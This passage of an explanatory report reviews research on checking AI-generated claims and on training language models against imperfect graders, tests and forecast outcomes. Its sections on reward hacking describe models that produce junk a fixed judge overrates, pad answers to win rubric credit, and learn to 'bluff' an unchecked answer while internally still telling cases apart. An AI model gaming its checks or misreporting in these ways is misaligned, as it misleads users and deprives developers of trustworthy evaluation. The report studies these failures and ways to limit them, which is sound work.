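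A system can also get through a gate by making claims that contain almost no information. "Speed limits can affect injuries in some circumstances" would pass easily but wouldn't help a councillor. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that standard factuality measures reward both empty and vague answers. It proposes also measuring how many answers still have content and whether they say enough to answer the question. These measures matter even more if developers train a system to pass the gate, because training then rewards vagueness.

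Checking claims one at a time can also miss a bad argument. For example, a gate could accept the dates when white-collar employment fell and when companies adopted AI, although the timing doesn't show that AI caused the drop. A gate can catch this by treating "these facts show that AI caused the drop" as another claim that needs evidence. Even a valid argument can mislead, as *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) points out, because true statements can suggest something false. "They argued, and then he left her" suggests that he left because of the argument, even if he had already decided to go.

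Finally, as with legal filings, checking what an answer contains doesn't reveal what it leaves out. *CliniCARE-Bench* also tested whether 16 systems cited the policy documents that applied to a patient's case. Between 95% and 100% of their citations led to real documents, and 76% to 90% of the documents they cited were relevant. But they cited only 41% to 70% of the documents that applied.

### Blocking a claim or labelling it

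When a gate finds no evidence for a claim, it can block the claim or show it with a label. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) allows the system to abstain or to give an answer that it marks as unverified.

In the earlier arithmetic, the gate withholds 42 true claims and 24 false ones in the thinly documented field. Showing them all does more good than harm if the harm from a false claim is less than 1.75 times the good from a true one. In the well-documented field, the gate withholds 7 true claims and 24 false ones, so the harm from a false claim would have to be less than 0.3 times the good from a true one. A label can make showing the claims safer if it leads readers to check before they act.

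Blocking is better when readers are likely to act without checking, when a mistake is hard to undo, or when another program will use the claim and ignore the label. A drafting tool should leave a case out of a court filing if it can't find the case, because the lawyer loses little by looking for another one. A system that orders drugs automatically should stop if it can't verify the dose.

Labelling a weakly supported claim is better than rejecting it when someone has to decide anyway and can investigate further. A physician treating a rare disease can't wait for a large trial. A treatment that helped three patients in published case reports may be the best option, and the physician needs to know that it exists and how weak the evidence is.

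The label on an unverified claim should give the reason, because "no source found", "sources conflict" and "not checked" call for different responses. Jülich's four reasons serve this purpose. If two-thirds of an answer were marked only "unverified", as would happen in the thinly documented field, readers would probably stop noticing the word. The system should correct or remove a claim that a reliable source contradicts, rather than just label it.

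Accepted claims also need careful labels. In the thinly documented field, 18% of them are false, so marking them "verified" would overstate their reliability. "Supported by a 2016 study of other roads" is more accurate, and the councillor can see from it what to check next.

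## Training and selecting AI systems against imperfect checks

Developers can use the same checks before deciding whether to release an answer, either to pick the best of several drafts or to train a model to write answers that pass. A mistake in the check then does more harm because it also changes what the model writes.

### Rewards from tests and their substitutes

In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For language models, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes preference tuning, where the reward comes from a judge trained to recognize what people like, from *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, where it comes from a program, such as a unit test.

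Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task and three pass the tests. Those three earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0, so the average is 0.375. GRPO, a common training method, makes the model more likely to write the programs that scored above average and less likely to write the others.

Law, medicine and policy have no such test, so developers substitute a proxy, a measurable stand-in for being right.

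| Substitute for the test | Proxy | How an answer can score well without being right |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Similarity to an expert's answer | It repeats the expert's mistake, or reaches the right conclusion for a bad reason |
| Rubric graded by a model | Number of criteria the grader thinks the answer meets | It mentions everything the criteria might ask for, including things that are false |
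| Citation check | Presence of a real, relevant source | The source doesn't support the claim |
| Later event | Score of the forecast once the outcome is known | The forecaster was lucky or copied a market price |

A reference answer can provide a reward without a judge. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) had a model reason about a question, then rewarded it according to the probability it gave the reference answer. On mathematics questions with short answers, this worked at least as well as marking answers right or wrong. On questions with long answers that no program could check, it only matched ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the reference answer. The model also came to write very little reasoning on those questions.

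Ball (2025) is more optimistic, arguing in *CAPE* that most requirements become objective once someone writes them down precisely. Five annotators agreed only moderately on whether an answer was good medical advice (kappa 0.42), but almost perfectly when they applied an explicit policy (0.98). The higher agreement is unsurprising, because annotators applying the policy were reporting a program's output. One of Ball's examples replaces "well-supported claim" with a rule that every factual statement must cite a provided document. A model could follow that rule and still cite documents that don't support its claims, as GPT-5.4 often did in its research reports.

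### What an imperfect check costs

A simple model shows how much a developer loses by selecting answers with an imperfect check. A system writes N answers, and the check picks the one with the highest score. Let P be an answer's score and G its true quality, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is the part of quality that the check can't detect. Z is independent of P, so picking the highest P leaves the average of Z at zero. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. A perfect check has ρ = 1, so an imperfect one yields ρ times the gain that a perfect one would.

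The best of N = 4 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting from four candidates with a perfect check improves quality by that much. With a check whose scores correlate with quality at ρ = 0.5, the average improvement is only 0.51 standard deviations. Matching the perfect check's improvement would take about 31 candidates, because the highest score would have to average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean.

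For very large N, the highest score grows like √(2 ln N), and the number of candidates needed becomes N^(1/ρ²). Here that formula gives 4⁴ = 256, which is far too many. Reddy M and Karmakar derived both results in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* and found that the formula overstated the number needed by 8 to 24 times when N was between 4 and 16.

In this model, any check that correlates positively with true quality helps, and adding candidates always improves the result. Real checks can perform worse than the model predicts, because a large enough pool will include some candidates that the check badly overrates.

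### Where experiments contradicted the model

Reddy M and Karmakar's September 2026 paper tests this on computer programs, because running a program shows how good it really is. In the simplest test, they chose among short arithmetic programs either by running them or by using a learned judge based only on surface features, such as which instructions a program contained. With 2,048 candidates, running them all found programs that scored 0.83 on average. The scores of the judge's choices rose until there were about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, barely above the 0.08 for a randomly chosen program.

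A larger test contradicted both the formula and the idea that a weak judge's choices always end up much worse. With 4,096 candidates, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of what a perfect check would have, but its choices levelled off instead of getting much worse. A stronger judge's choices kept improving throughout.

The formula failed in the other direction for a language model that judged Python code by reading it. The model's scores correlated only 0.12 with the test results, yet the programs it picked from 32 candidates achieved 74% of the best available score. Part of this mismatch comes from the measure, because even a judge that chose at random would get well above zero if most of the candidates were decent. A revised formula that uses rankings and the actual spread of quality had a median error of about 4% on these data.

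This problem can arise even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. Reddy M and Karmakar took 32 ordinary attempts at each task and picked the one the judge overrated most. For these attempts, the judge's score exceeded the true score by 0.53 on average. When they told a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, most of the code was correct.

### A trickle of real outcomes

Reddy M and Karmakar also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write Python, using a different reward in each of four runs. Three runs used a simple learned judge. The judge stayed fixed in one of these. In the other two, the researchers updated it every 25 steps using a tenth of the model's recent programs, labelled by another AI model in one run and by real tests in the other. The fourth run used real tests for every program.

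| Reward | Judge's score at the end | Real test score at the end | Best real score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Judge updated with AI labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Judge updated with real tests | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real tests on every program | – | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The model trained against the fixed judge ended up writing useless fragments about 17 tokens long, which the judge rated higher than the working programs from the other runs. Testing a tenth of the programs gave 86% of the final score achieved by testing all of them.

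Each reward was used in only one run. Even the run with real tests ended a third below its best stretch, so a faulty judge may not explain the whole decline in the others. A proposed warning sign, the judge's average error on the tested programs, had almost no relation to how much the judge was overrating the model's work at the time.

It is unknown whether the method would work in law or medicine, where outcomes take longer to appear and are harder to interpret. Treatment rarely failed in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, so following up a tenth of similar patients would reveal little about which advice was better.

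### Learning only from failed checks

Many checks test a condition that a right answer must meet but a wrong one may meet too, such as whether the cases cited in a brief exist. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often answers that pass such checks are wrong. Of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong in one benchmark and 65% in another. Ordinary training rewards these wrong programs as much as correct ones.

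Xu and colleagues' method makes failed answers less likely and never directly rewards an answer for passing. Because a failure doesn't show what the model should have written instead, the method gives more weight to questions on which a larger share of the model's 16 attempts passed. It excludes questions on which all 16 failed.

Across five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, training on failures raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for ordinary training. Ordinary training was much better when the model had one attempt. On one set of programming problems, the model with ordinary training solved 37.2%, while the model trained on failures solved 26.9%, barely more than the untrained model's 25.0%. The gain over 16 attempts is useful to a programmer who can test them all, but not to a councillor who has 16 conflicting answers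 about a speed limit and can't tell which is right.

The method also depends on rejected answers actually being wrong. When the model checked its own mathematics, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it caught only about one in eight of its wrong answers. In law, lookups fail for some real citations, so a developer who treated every failed lookup as a fabrication would train the model to avoid citing real cases.

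### When rewards teach a model to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) analyses rewards based on checks that can confirm one answer but not its opposite. Suppose a model has to say whether a program has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and running the program on that input confirms the failure. No set of tests can confirm that a program is correct, so a model that answers "correct" gets the reward without a check.

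Suppose a model receives a reward of *b* for answering "correct", which is not checked, and a reward of *r* for a counterexample that works. Its counterexamples work with probability *p*. On a buggy program, answering "correct" always yields *b*, while looking for the bug yields *pr* on average. Training therefore tends to favour the false answer when *b* is greater than *pr*. If 70% of the counterexamples work, the reward for a working counterexample has to be more than 1.43 times the reward for the unchecked answer to make looking for the bug the better strategy.

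Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold with small models in seven conditions, covering logic problems, code and school mathematics. No run in which *pr* exceeded *b* ended in bluffing. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because the model got better at the honest task before bluffing took over. To test this explanation, they replaced the checked reward with a random one that had the same average at the start, so getting better at the task no longer raised the reward. All nine random-reward runs below the threshold ended in bluffing.

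Rewarding counterexamples much more heavily caused the opposite error. When *pr* was three times *b*, two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. Starting with a large reward for counterexamples and reducing it once the model had improved worked better.

The bluffing models could still tell the cases apart. On one set of logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal activity. The classifier still separated true from false cases in all ten models that had collapsed, although their answers no longer reflected the difference.

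The same arithmetic applies to rewards for abstention. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.7 − 0.3λ by answering, which is negative if λ is above about 2.3. A penalty above that level would train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it usually gets right. A legal model might similarly learn to call settled questions "unsettled" if its grader accepted that answer without research, though these experiments did not test legal questions.

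### Rubrics in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three leading models then checked the grades.

With the weak grader, the training score kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. Of the medical criteria that this grader newly marked as met, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were giving credit when only half of a two-part requirement was met, or inferring a statement that wasn't in the answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar problem "vacuous credit", in which a grader gives high marks for information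 missing from the answer.

A stronger grader can't fix a rubric that measures the wrong things. On 85.8% of questions, judges using the medical rubrics preferred answers from the model trained with the strong grader. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular content, so long answers scored well even when they contained errors.

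Results were more favourable on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving on it until the end of training. But HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to things an answer should contain, so it partly shares the flaw. Physicians also often disagree about whether an answer meets its criteria.

Other 2026 papers report partial repairs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric training lowered the quality of medical answers by about 29 points over three runs, on a scale where the untrained model scores 50. A revised method still lowered it by about 16 points. In science, two AI judges disagreed about whether the more complete answers were worth their extra length.

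*Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports the strongest result, using a reward that also counts how much of an answer is relevant to the rubric. When judges compared answers without a rubric, this reward had a win rate of 68.0% in medicine, compared with 10.6% for a reward that counted only coverage, and 61.5% compared with 42.5% in science. These results show that much of the damage is avoidable, but the verdicts in all of these studies come mainly from AI judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) acknowledges that its stronger judge "is not ground truth". None of these results shows that patients would do better with the trained model's advice.

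### Rewards from resolved forecasts

Forecasting offers a more independent standard, because a longer answer can't change the outcome a model is scored against, such as an election result. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The model makes four separate forecasts of an event using only information from before it. Once the outcome is known, each forecast is scored based on the probability it gave to that outcome, and training favours the forecasts that score above the average of the four.

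Because outcomes are scarce, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used each one several times in *AlphaBet*. Their model, GLM-4.5-Air, searched the news and made forecasts on several dates before each of 1,028 Polymarket events, which gave 3,965 training examples. They then tested the model on later events, using a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes and so runs from 0 to 2.

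| | Brier score on Forecast-Dojo | Brier score on FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities. When Ye and colleagues gave the model the same articles before and after training, its score was about 0.06 better after training. The articles the trained model found improved scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. The trained model also scored 0.035 better without any articles, so part of the gain came from better-calibrated confidence.

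On Forecast-Dojo, the trained model still typically gave the actual outcome a probability about a third lower than the crowd's, though this was up from about half the crowd's before training. Ye and colleagues also found that a standard step in GRPO, dividing rewards by their spread within each group, made forecasts overconfident without significantly changing how often the outcome rated most likely was correct. Training with a fair scoring rule can therefore still produce bad probabilities if the training method distorts the rewards.

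Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and improved its calibration by 30% to 40%. On 265 questions, it scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, at about 5% of the cost, but the difference (0.254 against 0.256) is too small to establish that it forecasts better.

### Whether imperfect checks are good enough

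The optimistic view is that a check only has to accept right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a mathematical version, in which such a check moves training towards right answers, though more slowly than a perfect check would. If the two rates are equal, the model learns nothing, and if the check accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, training moves towards wrong answers. By this standard, a grader that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would be good enough.

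*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested the effect of adding random errors to a code grader. When the grader wrongly passed 5% of incorrect code and wrongly failed 5% of correct code, the model's best test score was 0.892. With both error rates at 30%, it was 0.869. At 50%, the grader's verdicts carried no information, yet the best score was still 0.781. Most of the score therefore didn't depend on the grader, which makes the small loss at 30% less impressive.

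Random errors are also the easy case, because a model can't learn to trigger them. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader did much better than chance before training, agreeing with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. Training nevertheless shifted the model toward the kinds of answer that the grader overrated, and the error rate on newly accepted criteria rose. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* doesn't cover this rise because it assumes fixed error rates.

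Training does not always make a real flaw in a check worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used code tests with natural gaps and found that training did not increase the overall share of wrongly rewarded programs. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks where the researchers could have predicted the problem.

The optimistic view is therefore most convincing for resolved forecasts. Luck affects individual scores, but a model can't control it, and the improvements carried over to new events. For rubrics and citation checks, the evidence favours the pessimistic view, because a model can easily add length, topics and sources without being right. Stronger graders and penalties for irrelevant material reduce the problem, but training then depends on how well the developer has anticipated how answers can go wrong.

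Developers can limit the damage from an imperfect check by keeping an independent measure out of training and stopping when that measure stops improving. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak grader, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of that gain, but the training score did not show the decline.
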